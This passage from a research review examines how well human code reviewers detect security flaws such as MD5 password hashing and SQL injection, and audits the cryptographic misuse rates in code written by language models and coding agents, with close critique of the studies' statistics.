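The most important finding for review, stated in Brun and colleagues' abstract, is that professionals with many years of experience made mistakes as often as relative novices. Both groups of researchers tested this by checking whether the number of blindspot puzzles each participant solved, out of four, rose with years of programming, skill in the language or the technical score based on self-rated knowledge. They found no significant effect in either language.

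For Java, Oliveira and colleagues published the estimates with their 95% confidence intervals, for both kinds of puzzle:

| Measure | Odds ratio, blindspot puzzles | Odds ratio, harmless puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Years of programming | 0.81 (0.15 to 4.45) | 3.47 (0.71 to 17.06) |
| Technical score | 0.93 (0.72 to 1.19) | 1.08 (0.87 to 1.34) |
| Skill in Java | 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45) | 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24) |

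The interval for years of programming is very wide. The data are compatible with more experience multiplying the odds of doing well on blindspot puzzles by more than four, or cutting them by 85%. The researchers don't say how much extra experience these figures refer to. It is probably more than one year, because 109 participants would normally give a much more precise estimate for a single year.

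The other two intervals are narrower, but they also don't rule out a sizeable effect. For example, if the true odds ratio for Java skill were 1.45 per point on the scale, a four-point difference would multiply the odds by about 4.4.

Experience had no significant effect on the harmless puzzles either, so the results do not show that hidden risks cancel an advantage that experienced developers otherwise have. Experience with Java probably helps people work out what a Java program does, though perhaps not when the program is this short. Each participant answered only two harmless puzzles, which may be too few to detect a benefit. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that experience does not help on the puzzles with hidden risks.

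The participants' backgrounds also limited what the experiments could find. Participants in both samples averaged about six years of programming. The Java professionals averaged 6.3 years and the students 5.8, so the two groups had similar experience. The Python preprint reports 6.9 years for professionals and 4.1 for students, although its text gives 5.3 for the students. Brun and colleagues counted anyone with more than a year in a professional setting as a professional. Some participants had much longer careers, but there can't have been many, so the experiments are least informative about the senior developer with twenty years of experience whom a company might appoint as its main reviewer.

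Results for other individual differences were inconsistent. Java participants who scored higher on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, did better on blindspot puzzles, but Python participants who scored higher did not. Python participants who were better at recalling a list of words after a delay also did better. Brun and colleagues suggest that a good memory helps developers recall earlier encounters with a function. If so, having seen a particular flaw before would help even if years of programming did not. But delayed recall was one of seven mental tests in the analysis, so its significant result could easily be due to chance.

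### What the Bayes factors add

Brun and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to distinguish a true absence of effect from an effect that the sample was too small to reveal. A factor of 1 means the data fit both hypotheses equally well, and a factor of 0.1 means the data are ten times as probable if experience has no effect as if it has one. They treated values between 0.33 and 1 as inconclusive and lower values as support for no effect. In the Python experiment, all the factors for measures of experience and skill were below 0.0001.

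Taken at face value, this means the data would be more than 10,000 times as probable if experience made no difference as if it did. But it is hard to see how an analysis of only 125 people, each of whom had answered four relevant puzzles, could provide such strong evidence.

The likely reason is that the hypothesis "experience has an effect" doesn't specify the size of the effect. The calculation therefore needs an assumption about which sizes are plausible, and Brun and colleagues do not state theirs. If the assumption gives a lot of weight to very large effects, the hypothesis predicts the data badly when the true effect is modest. The Bayes factor will then favour "no effect", even though experience helps somewhat.

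The choice of method can also lower the Bayes factor. One common approximation uses the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises a statistical model for each additional predictor. If a predictor explains nothing in a sample of *n* people, this method gives a Bayes factor of 1/√*n*, which is about 0.09 for 125 people. The penalties multiply, so three such predictors tested together give 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The evidence for "no effect" therefore appears to grow simply because the researchers tested more predictors at once. The published values are even lower, so this calculation on 125 people cannot have produced them.

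The Bayes factors make a huge benefit of experience less likely, but a moderate benefit would still matter to a company choosing reviewers. For example, if experienced developers had solved 50% of the Python blindspot puzzles and everyone else 36%, the odds ratio would have been about 1.8. Confidence intervals would show whether the data exclude a difference of this size, but Brun and colleagues report only significance tests and Bayes factors for the effect of experience in Python.

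### A smaller replication

Ivory and colleagues ran the newest version of the experiment in late 2023 with 37 freelance Python programmers recruited through an advertisement for a "Code Review". Each participant solved eight of the Python puzzles, six of which had a blindspot. The odds ratio for the presence of a blindspot was 0.28, between the earlier results for Java and Python. The researchers call this a larger effect than the one in the original Python experiment, but by odds ratio it was smaller, because 0.28 is closer to 1 than the original 0.17. The finding that blindspots make puzzles harder has now appeared in three separate samples.

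They again found no significant effect of experience and report a Bayes factor of 0.09 in favour of no effect. Their published statistics match the approximation described above. Under that approximation, with the 34 people in this analysis and three predictors, the factor would have been only 0.005 if experience had explained none of the variation in scores. The three measures together accounted for about 15% of the variation, compared with about 9% expected by chance. This is not evidence that experience helps, but it also falls far short of showing that it doesn't.

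The researchers estimate that a study would need 144 participants to reliably detect an effect of Python experience and 203 to detect one of general technical proficiency. These estimates are rough because they come from simulated participants, created by adding random variation to the answers of the 37 real freelancers, so any coincidental pattern in those answers carries over into the simulation. In the simulation, Python experience slightly improved scores, while general proficiency slightly lowered them.

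Ivory and colleagues also tried to test the theory of heuristics more directly by checking whether people who tend to think things through are better at spotting blindspots. One measure was a set of three trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. 78% of the freelancers answered all three correctly, compared with 17% of people in the original study of this test. The researchers suspect that some participants asked ChatGPT, which nobody had forbidden. A questionnaire about rational decision-making gave an inconclusive result.

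If participants used a language model on the puzzles, their scores partly reflect the model's answers. That would be a flaw in measuring how well people reason alone, but it would make the experiment more realistic, since developers who review code today can ask a model what an unfamiliar call does.

### Familiarity and security knowledge

The experiments are even less conclusive about the other kinds of expertise, namely familiarity with the particular function and security practice.

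Brun and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the functions in a puzzle did not affect participants' ability to solve it. However, the analysis they describe only compares the average familiarity ratings of puzzles with and without a blindspot, which were about equal. Testing the conclusion would require comparing people who knew a function with people who did not. Ivory and colleagues found that familiarity, difficulty, effort and confidence ratings, tested together, did not predict correct answers. In a separate analysis, confidence did predict them, with the odds of a correct answer rising by a factor of 1.23 for each point on the ten-point scale. However, the blindspots in the larger experiments did not noticeably lower participants' confidence.

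The evidence on whether security knowledge helps is mixed. In the 2014 study by Oliveira and colleagues, people who had taken a security class or received training scored somewhat higher. The correlation was about 0.3 among the 40 participants in that analysis, right at the conventional limit of statistical significance. These participants had eventually received hints and warnings, which may have given them a chance to use what they had learned. Ivory and colleagues, who never mentioned security before the puzzles, found no benefit from security knowledge or experience. However, they estimated that detecting an effect of security experience would take about 1,500 people, 40 times as many as they had.

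None of these studies recruited security specialists as a separate group, and the broad technical score in the large Java and Python experiments could not be used to identify them. Brun and colleagues warn against relying on one experienced reviewer, but their evidence comes from people with general programming experience. Their experiments did not test review by a security specialist.

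## Experiments in which reviewers look for planted vulnerabilities

The puzzle experiments pointed participants toward the risky behaviour, but a reviewer at work has to decide what to look at. Several research groups have come closer to real code review by planting a vulnerability in a piece of code, asking people to review it and counting how many report the flaw.

### A security review by thirty developers

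*Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) summarises an experiment, published in 2013, in which Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types. One was SQL injection, and the others let an attacker run a script in another user's browser or make that browser send requests the user never intended. No reviewer found all seven vulnerabilities.

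None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws, but this could happen even if reviewers typically found most of them. If each reviewer had a 60% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, only about 3% of reviewers would find all seven, and there would be a 43% chance that none of the 30 did. The result does rule out very high detection rates, since at 90% per flaw nearly half the reviewers would have found all seven.

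According to Thompson, reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, with a correlation of 0.39. Some of their apparent skill may therefore be a willingness to report anything suspicious.

More experienced reviewers were not significantly more accurate or effective. But in a sample of 30, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so a moderate benefit of experience could easily have gone undetected.

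### Reviewers who did not know the study was about security

Edmundson and colleagues' reviewers knew they were looking for vulnerabilities. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) told their 146 participants only that the study aimed to improve code review. Most were software developers, and 64% reviewed code daily. They reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations.

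For 80 participants, the code contained an SQL injection flaw because it inserted an employee ID into a database query without checking it. The other 66 saw a version that let employees buy extra vacation days without checking that the number was positive, so anyone who entered a negative number would receive money. Both flaws come from unchecked input, but only the first is an API misuse.

After this review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and invited those who had missed it to look again:

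| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it in the first review | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Negative number of days | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

The paper's text gives 18% for the negative number, but 14 of 66 is 21%. It also describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio (6.9, with an interval from 3.3 to 14.6). The detection rate was only about three times as high.

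Nearly two-thirds of the reviewers noticed an insecure database call without prompting. This is the most encouraging result for human review in any of these experiments, but the flaw, SQL injection, is unusually famous. Textbooks show the same pattern of text joined to a query, while most cryptographic misuses have no comparably famous pattern. Many participants said SQL injection was common and easy to spot, and they could recognise it without working out an attack. To find the other flaw, a reviewer had to imagine someone entering a negative number, much as participants in the `setDate` puzzle had to imagine someone sending a command instead of a date.

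Carelessness doesn't explain the misses well. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug that affected only an unusual case, and 76 of the 146 participants found it. Those participants were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability than those who missed the bug. Participants who explained why they had missed the negative number most often cited a lack of attention and a focus on other aspects of the code. Eight said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

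A few participants had noticed the SQL injection in the first review but were not confident enough to report it until the warning. The detection rate therefore slightly understates how many reviewers notice a problem, though noticing it helps only if they report it.

The warning appears to have helped 20 people, but they also had a second look at the code. No group looked twice without a warning, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

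### Freelancers and password storage

In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelance developers to review code for storing passwords. Before the review, they prompted half of the freelancers to consider security, which significantly increased their security awareness. Overall, almost half the participants wanted to release the insecure code, although the freelancers said they felt responsible for security.

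A reviewer may notice a weakness and still consider the code good enough to release, or may reject the code for an unrelated reason, so whether a reviewer would release code doesn't directly measure whether they noticed the flaw. But the release decision is closer to what a company cares about, since the reviewer's approval lets the code through.

In *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code* (2022), Rauf, Lopez and colleagues also recruited freelancers, 124 in all, and did not mention security before the review. Participants read two pieces of Python code from a security training platform and wrote what they noticed, what they would improve and why. The researchers awarded one point for identifying a vulnerability and one for proposing a change that would remove it. They scored the two steps separately because developers sometimes recommend a secure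 change for reasons unrelated to security.

Scores were very low. The researchers wanted to test whether participants would pay more attention to security if they first thought of themselves as members of the developer community. They found no significant effect, but a check showed that the exercise had not changed how participants saw themselves, so the idea remains untested. The low scores are still informative about unprompted review, though freelancers answering a short online questionnaire have less at stake than employees reviewing their own company's product.

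### MD5 in a password class

The experiment most relevant to cryptographic API misuse is by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that let users register for a web service. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. It contained two vulnerabilities:

- The class that handled passwords set its hash algorithm to `"MD5"`, which is unsafe for passwords.
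- When a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received no security instruction. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same instruction plus a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general questions, and the other's had 7 tailored questions that all applied to this code.

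| Group | Reviewers | Reported MD5 | Reported the password in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 7 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 25 (61%) | 19 (46%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 20 (57%) | 16 (46%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 28 (68%) | 19 (46%) |

The published table prints 61% for the 28 reviewers in the last row, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

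Without an instruction, about four in five reviewers approved of MD5 or did not object to it. The 95% interval for the 21% who objected is roughly 11% to 38%, so even at the upper end most reviewers would miss the flaw. MD5 is also relatively easy to catch, because its name appears in the code and it has been widely known to be weak for years. The flaw in `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`, by contrast, is a default that the code doesn't show. Reviewers in this experiment did not see that call, but there is little reason to expect that they would catch it more often.

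Of the 117 instructed reviewers, 84 (72%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 8 of the 33 uninstructed reviewers (24%), a threefold increase in the detection rate. Braz and colleagues state that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is again an odds ratio (7.95). For MD5 alone, the odds ratio between the first two groups is 5.8, with a wide interval from about 2 to 16.

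One weakness of the design is that 357 of the 522 people who opened the study did not finish it. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may have become different as people left. If the instruction discouraged people who knew little about security, for example, those who stayed would have done better even without the instruction. Dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the effect is large.

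### Missing attention and missing knowledge

An instruction to look for security problems doesn't tell anyone that MD5 is weak. The reviewers it helped must have already known this, or known enough to look it up. If the groups were otherwise alike, the results for MD5 suggest a rough division of every 100 reviewers:

- 21 notice the flaw without an instruction.
- 40 notice it only if someone tells them to look for security problems.
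- 39 miss it even then.

The middle figure is uncertain, with an interval from about 19 to 60. It counts failures of attention, while the last group is probably mostly reviewers who lacked the knowledge. On these figures, one sentence of instruction would prevent about half of the misses in an ordinary review.

Participants' own explanations support this reading. After the review, the researchers revealed both flaws and asked why people had missed them. Uninstructed reviewers most often said they missed the password in the log because they were focusing on something other than security (nine mentions, against four for a lack of knowledge). For MD5, they cited a lack of knowledge or experience more often (ten mentions) than a different focus (five). Most instructed reviewers who missed MD5 also blamed a lack of knowledge. One participant with a checklist had considered MD5 and "estimated during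 the review that it was a good choice".

Review time fits the same pattern. Longer reviews were significantly more likely to find the password in the log, but not significantly more likely to find the use of MD5. Extra time would help a reviewer who had overlooked a line, but not one who had read it and seen nothing wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two estimates are too close to show a real difference between the flaws.

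Attention and knowledge are also hard to separate cleanly. Participants could search the web, and one found the problem by looking up how strong MD5 was, so an instruction can lead reviewers to learn something they didn't know. Some of the 39 who missed the flaw despite the instruction may also have known about MD5 but overlooked the line.

Third, the instruction may have made reviewers more willing to complain. Braz and colleagues do not report the number of false alarms, and no group reviewed a version with a secure hash function, so nobody knows how many instructed reviewers would have objected to that too. Edmundson and colleagues found a correlation between real and false reports, which gives this explanation some support. But it is unlikely to be the main explanation for the MD5 result, because many of the reviewers who found the flaw correctly explained what was wrong with MD5.

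An instruction could well have less effect at work. Participants in the experiment read it once, just before reviewing code that contained two vulnerabilities. Reviewers who saw the same sentence above every pull request would usually find no vulnerabilities and might soon stop reading it. A standing expectation evidently doesn't have the same effect as an instruction for the task at hand. In the survey by Braz and Bacchelli, 126 of the 182 respondents worked for companies or projects that expected developers to ensure security, including through code review, yet very few mentioned security until the researchers raised it.

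Security instructions may also draw reviewers' limited attention away from other problems. In the 2021 experiment, none of the participants who looked again after the warning reported the ordinary bug, though they had little reason to, since they were looking for a vulnerability. The 2022 experiment did not measure whether instructed reviewers overlooked other kinds of problem.

### Why the checklists added so little

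The checklists came from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. Braz and colleagues shortened its 78-item list and made sure both versions covered the two planted flaws. Neither version significantly improved detection compared with the instruction alone.

The lack of improvement for MD5 makes sense if the reviewers who still missed it didn't know it was insecure. A checklist can remind a reviewer to check the hash algorithm, but a reviewer who believes MD5 is secure will still accept it. The lack of improvement for the password in the log is harder to explain, because an item about sensitive data in logs should help people who had overlooked the line. Some participants said the item did help, and went back to the logging code after reading it. Others ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review, which may have reduced its benefit. Of the 76 people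 with a checklist, 32 found it helpful.

The results leave open the possibility that checklists help. For MD5, the regression, which adjusts for differences between participants, gives the tailored checklist an odds ratio of 1.33 compared with the instruction alone. The interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.1, so the tailored checklist could have helped or hindered reviewers considerably. Even if it did help, only someone who already knew the flaw could have written it.

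### Other cryptographic misuses, with false alarms counted

A later experiment covers more kinds of cryptographic misuse and does report false alarms. In *Write, Read, or Fix?*, Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (2024) examined whether researchers could study secure programming without making participants write code. They gave Python programmers two short encryption programs containing five vulnerabilities and six ordinary bugs. About two-thirds of the programmers were freelancers, and the rest were recruited through university mailing lists. One group of 37 read the code without running it and commented on what they would change. Another group of 40 could run the code and its tests, and fixed whatever they thought was wrong.

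Between them, the readers found 75 of the 185 vulnerabilities they could have found, or 41%. They raised only 8 objections to things that were not planted vulnerabilities, so indiscriminate objections do not explain the detection rate in this experiment. Some of those 8 were reasonable security concerns outside the assigned task.

Detection varied with the type of misuse. Eighteen of the 37 readers (49%) noticed a constant initialization vector, but only 11 (30%) noticed the insecure encryption mode, ECB. Two readers complained that the encryption lacked an initialization vector without realising that the code used ECB, which doesn't take one. Some of the others may have accepted ECB because the program used it to encrypt a randomly generated key, in which repeated blocks are unlikely.

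For 14 of the 75 vulnerabilities they identified, readers proposed a change that would not have solved the problem. For instance, some noticed that the program used too few iterations to turn a password into a key, but raised the number only to 1,000, the number recommended in the library's outdated documentation. The current recommendation was 10,000.

Participants who could run the code did much worse, finding 24 of 200 vulnerabilities (12%). All of them began by running it, and 31 of the 40 moved on as soon as it ran successfully. The tests did not detect any of the vulnerabilities, but participants apparently took a passing test to mean that they had finished. Fulton and colleagues offered a bonus for finding ordinary bugs but not for finding vulnerabilities, which probably made participants more likely to stop there. But pull requests usually arrive with passing tests, and reviewers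 may draw the same conclusion.

The readers' 41% lies between the 21% and 61% for MD5 in the previous experiment, but the figures are not directly comparable. Fulton and colleagues gave their readers short programs that were almost entirely cryptography. In the registration code, the hash algorithm was one line among 160, and in a real pull request it might be one among thousands.

### What predicted success

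Years of experience did not significantly predict detection in either of the experiments by Braz and colleagues. This agrees with Edmundson and colleagues' result and with the puzzle experiments, but none of these studies rules out a useful benefit from experience. In the 2022 experiment, among the 117 reviewers who had an instruction, the odds of finding MD5 changed by a factor of 1.09 for each step up the scale of professional experience, with an interval from about 0.76 to 1.56. At the ends of that interval, three steps up the scale would multiply the odds by nearly four or cut them by more than half.

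The 2021 analysis is even less reliable. It tested 24 predictors using 66 successful detections, although a common rule of thumb calls for about ten detections per predictor. Apart from the type of flaw, two predictors were significant. Participants who reviewed code more often did better, as did those who said they actively considered vulnerabilities while writing code. In 2022, frequent reviewers were no better at finding either flaw. Those who said they considered vulnerabilities were better at finding the password in the log, but not MD5.

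Braz and colleagues found that all their measures of security practice were significantly related to finding MD5 when tested separately. These included having dealt with security incidents, looking for vulnerabilities as part of the job, and considering them during design, coding and review. None of the measures was significant in the regression, which tests them together.

Both results can be right. Someone who looks for vulnerabilities at work probably also considers them while designing and coding, so the measures overlap. The regression estimates what each measure adds when the others stay the same, and with 150 participants it may be unable to attribute the effect to any one of them. The separate tests don't account for other differences between participants, and running many of them increases the risk of a chance result. The most reasonable reading is that people with security habits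 were better at spotting MD5, but the experiment can't identify which habit matters or whether the habit itself is the cause.

The evidence that training helps is even less clear. In the 2021 experiment, participants who had taken a security course were significantly more likely to find the SQL injection, but Braz and colleagues found no such relationship for MD5 in 2022. A course may well cover SQL injection but not hash functions.

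These experiments leave open how well security specialists detect cryptographic misuse. While preparing the 2022 experiment, the researchers asked two security engineers, with five and two years of professional experience, to try the version with the general checklist. They read the code before the checklist, and both found both flaws. However, two ordinary participants from the general checklist group would both have found MD5 about a third of the time, and the engineers may have looked harder than a participant would because they were also helping to test the materials. The 2021 sample included one penetration tester (someone paid to attack systems to find their weaknesses) and one person who looked for vulnerabilities in return for rewards, far too few to analyse. Fulton and colleagues' participants had an average of 1.2 years of security experience.

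### Adding more reviewers

If one reviewer often misses a flaw, a company can assign several. Suppose that each reviewer has a 21% chance of reporting MD5 and that they work independently. The chance that three reviewers all miss it is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 49%, so at least one of them finds it 51% of the time. The same calculation for the other results of the 2022 experiment gives:

| Reviewers | At least one reports MD5 | At least one reports the password in the log |
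|---|---|---|
| One, no instruction | 21% | 3% |
| Three, no instruction | 51% | 9% |
| One, security instruction | 61% | 46% |
| Three, security instruction | 94% | 85% |

One instructed reviewer would do better than three uninstructed ones on both flaws. It would take 13 uninstructed reviewers to reach a 95% chance of catching MD5. These figures are uncertain because the samples were small. Given the interval for a single uninstructed reviewer, three of them might find MD5 anywhere from about 30% to 76% of the time.

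Assuming independence is also optimistic, because colleagues often share training, documentation and habits. If nobody in 60% of teams knows that MD5 is weak, and each member of the other teams has a 53% chance of reporting it, the average reviewer still finds the flaw 21% of the time, but a team of three finds it only 36% of the time. If teammates always notice and miss the same things, the second and third reviewers add nothing.

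Reviewers may also rely on one another. Three of the uninstructed participants in 2022 said detecting the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues will read the same change has even more reason to think that finding flaws is someone else's job. Adding reviewers also increases the chance of a false alarm, just as it increases the chance of a detection. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, three independent reviewers have a 27% chance of raising at least one.

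None of the 30 developers in Edmundson and colleagues' study found all seven vulnerabilities alone, which supports combining reviewers. But according to Braz and colleagues, Edmundson's team warned that manual review could be expensive and impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several people.

Evidence from real projects is mixed on whether more reviewers improve security. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found initial evidence that reviews with more than two reviewers uncover more security issues. But *SeRe* (2026), which presents a dataset of security-related reviews, reports that Thompson and Wagner analysed 3,126 open-source projects and found that the number of reviewers had little effect on vulnerabilities, although thorough review was associated with fewer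 of them. Neither result isolates the effect of an extra reviewer, because projects don't assign reviewers at random. A risky change may attract more reviewers and also contain more flaws, so extra reviewers could appear to find more issues without appearing to reduce the number of vulnerabilities that remain.

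## Audits of the security errors in model-generated code

In the review experiments, researchers chose which flaws to plant, so the results apply to model-generated code only if coding models make similar errors. To find out, other researchers have audited models by asking each one for many programs and counting the flaws. Such audits become outdated quickly, and as of December 2026, most of the models in the audits described here are more than a year old.

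### Security calls in Java

Lu and colleagues gave two models the same 12 Java tasks. Nine involve cryptography, such as encrypting data, hashing it, deriving a key from a password and storing a key. The other three involve secure network connections. The models were Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released two years ago, and an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. Each task came in three wordings, and each model wrote 30 programs per wording, which makes 1,080 programs per model.

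The basic prompt described the task and asked for a complete program in a single class, with a main function to test it. It did not mention security. The researchers counted a program as valid if it used the required API and compiled, after small repairs such as adding a missing import. They ran the detector CryptoGuard on the valid programs, and the first author also read all of them, at first without seeing CryptoGuard's reports. This reading should have removed many false alarms like those Chen and colleagues found in CryptoGuard's reports on Android apps, but no second person checked the first author's judgements.

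| | GPT-5.5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Valid programs | 1,019 (94.4%) | 973 (90.1%) |
| Valid programs with a misuse | 373 (36.6% of valid) | 569 (58.5% of valid) |

The misuse rates behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Every valid program that Llama wrote contained a misuse on six of the tasks: encryption with a single key, message authentication codes (which show whether someone has altered a message), key derivation, secure sockets, hostname verification and certificate validation. Based on the published totals, these six tasks account for between 76% and 87% of Llama's flawed programs. Neither model produced any detected misuse on public-key encryption or digital signatures. GPT-5.5 also had none on random number generation, but it often misused the APIs for key derivation, key storage and secure sockets.

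A different dozen tasks could therefore have produced much higher or lower overall rates from the same models. Programs written from the same prompt also tend to resemble one another, so the 1,080 programs provide much less information than programs from 1,080 separate tasks would.

The socket task shows how a program can do what the prompt asks and still be insecure. These lines of Java open an encrypted connection:

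```java
SSLSocket socket = (SSLSocket) SSLSocketFactory.getDefault()
        .createSocket("example.com", 443);
socket.startHandshake();
```

Java checks that a recognised authority issued the server's certificate, but for a plain socket like this one it does not check that the certificate belongs to `example.com`. An attacker who can intercept the connection and has a valid certificate for another site could impersonate the server. Enabling the missing check takes about three more lines of code. Lu and colleagues suggest that misuse is common in tasks like this because programmers must make several security decisions that are not in the task description.

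Like the students in the password experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues, the models did better when told to write secure code. When the prompt also required secure, modern code without outdated algorithms, GPT-5.5's misuse rate fell from 36.6% to 17.7%, but Llama's only from 58.5% to 53.3%.

Giving the models documentation, secure examples and warnings relevant to the task helped more. The best automatic method of selecting this material gave misuse rates of 5.6% for GPT-5.5 and 25.8% for Llama. When GPT-5.5 received only descriptions of known misuses, it produced no detected misuse in 1,016 valid programs. But the researchers took these descriptions from the same list of misuses they then checked for, so the result doesn't show that the model would avoid others. GPT-5.5 evidently can write secure versions of many of these calls but often doesn't unless the prompt mentions security, much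 like the reviewers who caught MD5 only after a security instruction.

The design may have raised the misuse rates. A main function that demonstrates key storage needs a password, and the easiest way to supply one is to hardcode it, which counts as a misuse. GPT-5.5 also ran with reasoning switched off and wrote its code in a single attempt, without compiling or testing it. A coding agent, which is a model that can edit files and run programs by itself, can revise its work before a reviewer sees it. But compiling and testing would not expose most of these misuses, so it is unclear how much lower an agent's misuse rate would be.

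The tasks come from an older audit by Mousavi and colleagues (2024), *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*. According to Lu and colleagues, about 70% of the programs that ChatGPT wrote for that audit contained a misuse, and on some tasks all of them did. The drop from about 70% to 36.6% suggests that models have improved, but the comparison is rough because different people judged the programs.

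### Encryption in Rust

Elsayed and colleagues asked GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and DeepSeek Coder (2023) for Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt a message. Rust's compiler is unusually strict, and only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. The researchers found a vulnerability in 32 of these, the 57% mentioned earlier.

That figure mostly reflects poor error handling, so it is not directly comparable to the similar misuse rates in the Java audit. All 32 programs had this flaw, typically because they used `unwrap()`, a Rust function that stops the program if an operation fails. An attacker could crash such a program by sending it a corrupted message, but this flaw alone would not let them read or forge messages.

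Only two of the 56 programs had a flaw that the researchers rated as critical, and human developers make both mistakes too. One program contained a constant key, the second most common misuse in the Android count by Egele and colleagues. The other encrypted two messages with the same key and nonce (the initialization vector in this type of encryption).

The published 95% interval for critical flaws runs from 1% to 12%, but the true uncertainty is probably greater. The researchers set the models to choose the most probable text at each step, so the ten programs from a given prompt may have been nearly identical. If so, the 56 compiled programs may include only a handful of different ones.

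The researchers attribute 41% of the 184 compilation failures to calls to functions that do not exist, but this share is probably too high. Their example of an invented function is `generate_nonce()`, yet their own security prompt recommends it and one of the programs that did compile calls it. Some of the failed programs may have called real functions without importing them.

One prompt asked the models to explain the security requirements before writing the program. The explanations were correct, but only 4 of the 60 resulting programs compiled, compared with 21 of 60 after a plain request. A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that the accompanying code is sound.

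### Newer models working as agents

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, audited whole web applications instead of single programs. Two coding agents each built 100 applications twice, once from a plain description and once with a paragraph of security requirements added. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5.

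Automatic scanners reported about 20 findings per application when the prompt was plain and 13.5 when it included security requirements. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of them, and many concern minor settings. In the source code that the agents wrote themselves, the scanners reported 103 high-severity findings across the 200 applications from plain prompts and 54 across the 200 from prompts with security requirements.

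Much of the reduction came from protections that the plain versions lacked, such as security headers, which instruct browsers to block certain attacks. A reviewer of the plain version would have had to notice that these protections were missing.

To meet the security paragraph's requirements, the agents also installed more libraries, roughly doubling the number that each application declared. High-severity warnings about known flaws in installed packages rose from 198 to 344, although the number per declared library did not increase. Andročec traced 116 of the warnings to `bcrypt`, a library for hashing passwords. The flaws were in other packages needed to build `bcrypt`, not in its own code. A reviewer reading the source would see a respectable way to store passwords but not the flawed packages, because the application's code never mentions them.

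Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents copy flaws from the code around them. They used more recent models: Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3. The Claude and GPT models are successors to the ones Andročec used, so they were at most about seven months old when the paper appeared in November 2026.

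The researchers removed code from 20 places in widely used C and C++ projects where someone had once found a memory-safety flaw, and asked agents to rewrite it from a short description. Each agent did this in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere included a safety measure, such as a check that data fits into the available memory, and one where that similar code was less secure. Although the task was identical, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the less secure version.

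The effect was much smaller when agents built a new web application in a folder that already contained unrelated ones. Insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no existing applications there. One likely reason is that the agents didn't need the existing applications for their task, whereas similar code in the same C project is a natural example to follow.

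When asked to explain their insecure solutions, the agents attributed them to existing code in 76.5% of cases. In a separate test, they recognised the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to look for bugs. Warning the agents about insecure code beforehand reduced the copying but did not stop it.

A copied flaw looks normal to a reviewer who judges a change partly by whether it matches the rest of the project. Human authors create the same problem when they copy from old code. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose places with a history of memory flaws, so their results don't indicate how often agents copy flaws in everyday work, or whether they copy insecure cryptographic calls as readily.

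### How model errors differ from human ones

The audits so far don't show whether a human would have done better on the same tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an early comparison in which Asare and colleagues took situations where a human developer had introduced a vulnerability into C or C++ code and had Copilot complete the same code. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable version more often than the corrected one, though not every time. This doesn't show that Copilot is safer than a human, because the study deliberately used only cases where the human had made the mistake.

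Two larger studies by another group use a broader baseline. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, collected about 507,000 Python and Java functions from GitHub, along with the programmers' descriptions of them. They then had a model write its own version of each function from the description and the function's first line. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added C, bringing the total to 787,562 functions.

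Most of the models are old. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5, from April 2023, for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B, from August 2025, for C. The others were DeepSeek-Coder, from 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder, from 2024.

The choice of human functions favours the humans in some ways. The Python and Java functions came from public projects ranked by popularity, where users and other developers may already have found and fixed some of the flaws. The models' versions were unreviewed first attempts. The human authors also knew the rest of the project, while the models were given only a description of one function. But the human functions were about twice as long, which left more room for flaws.

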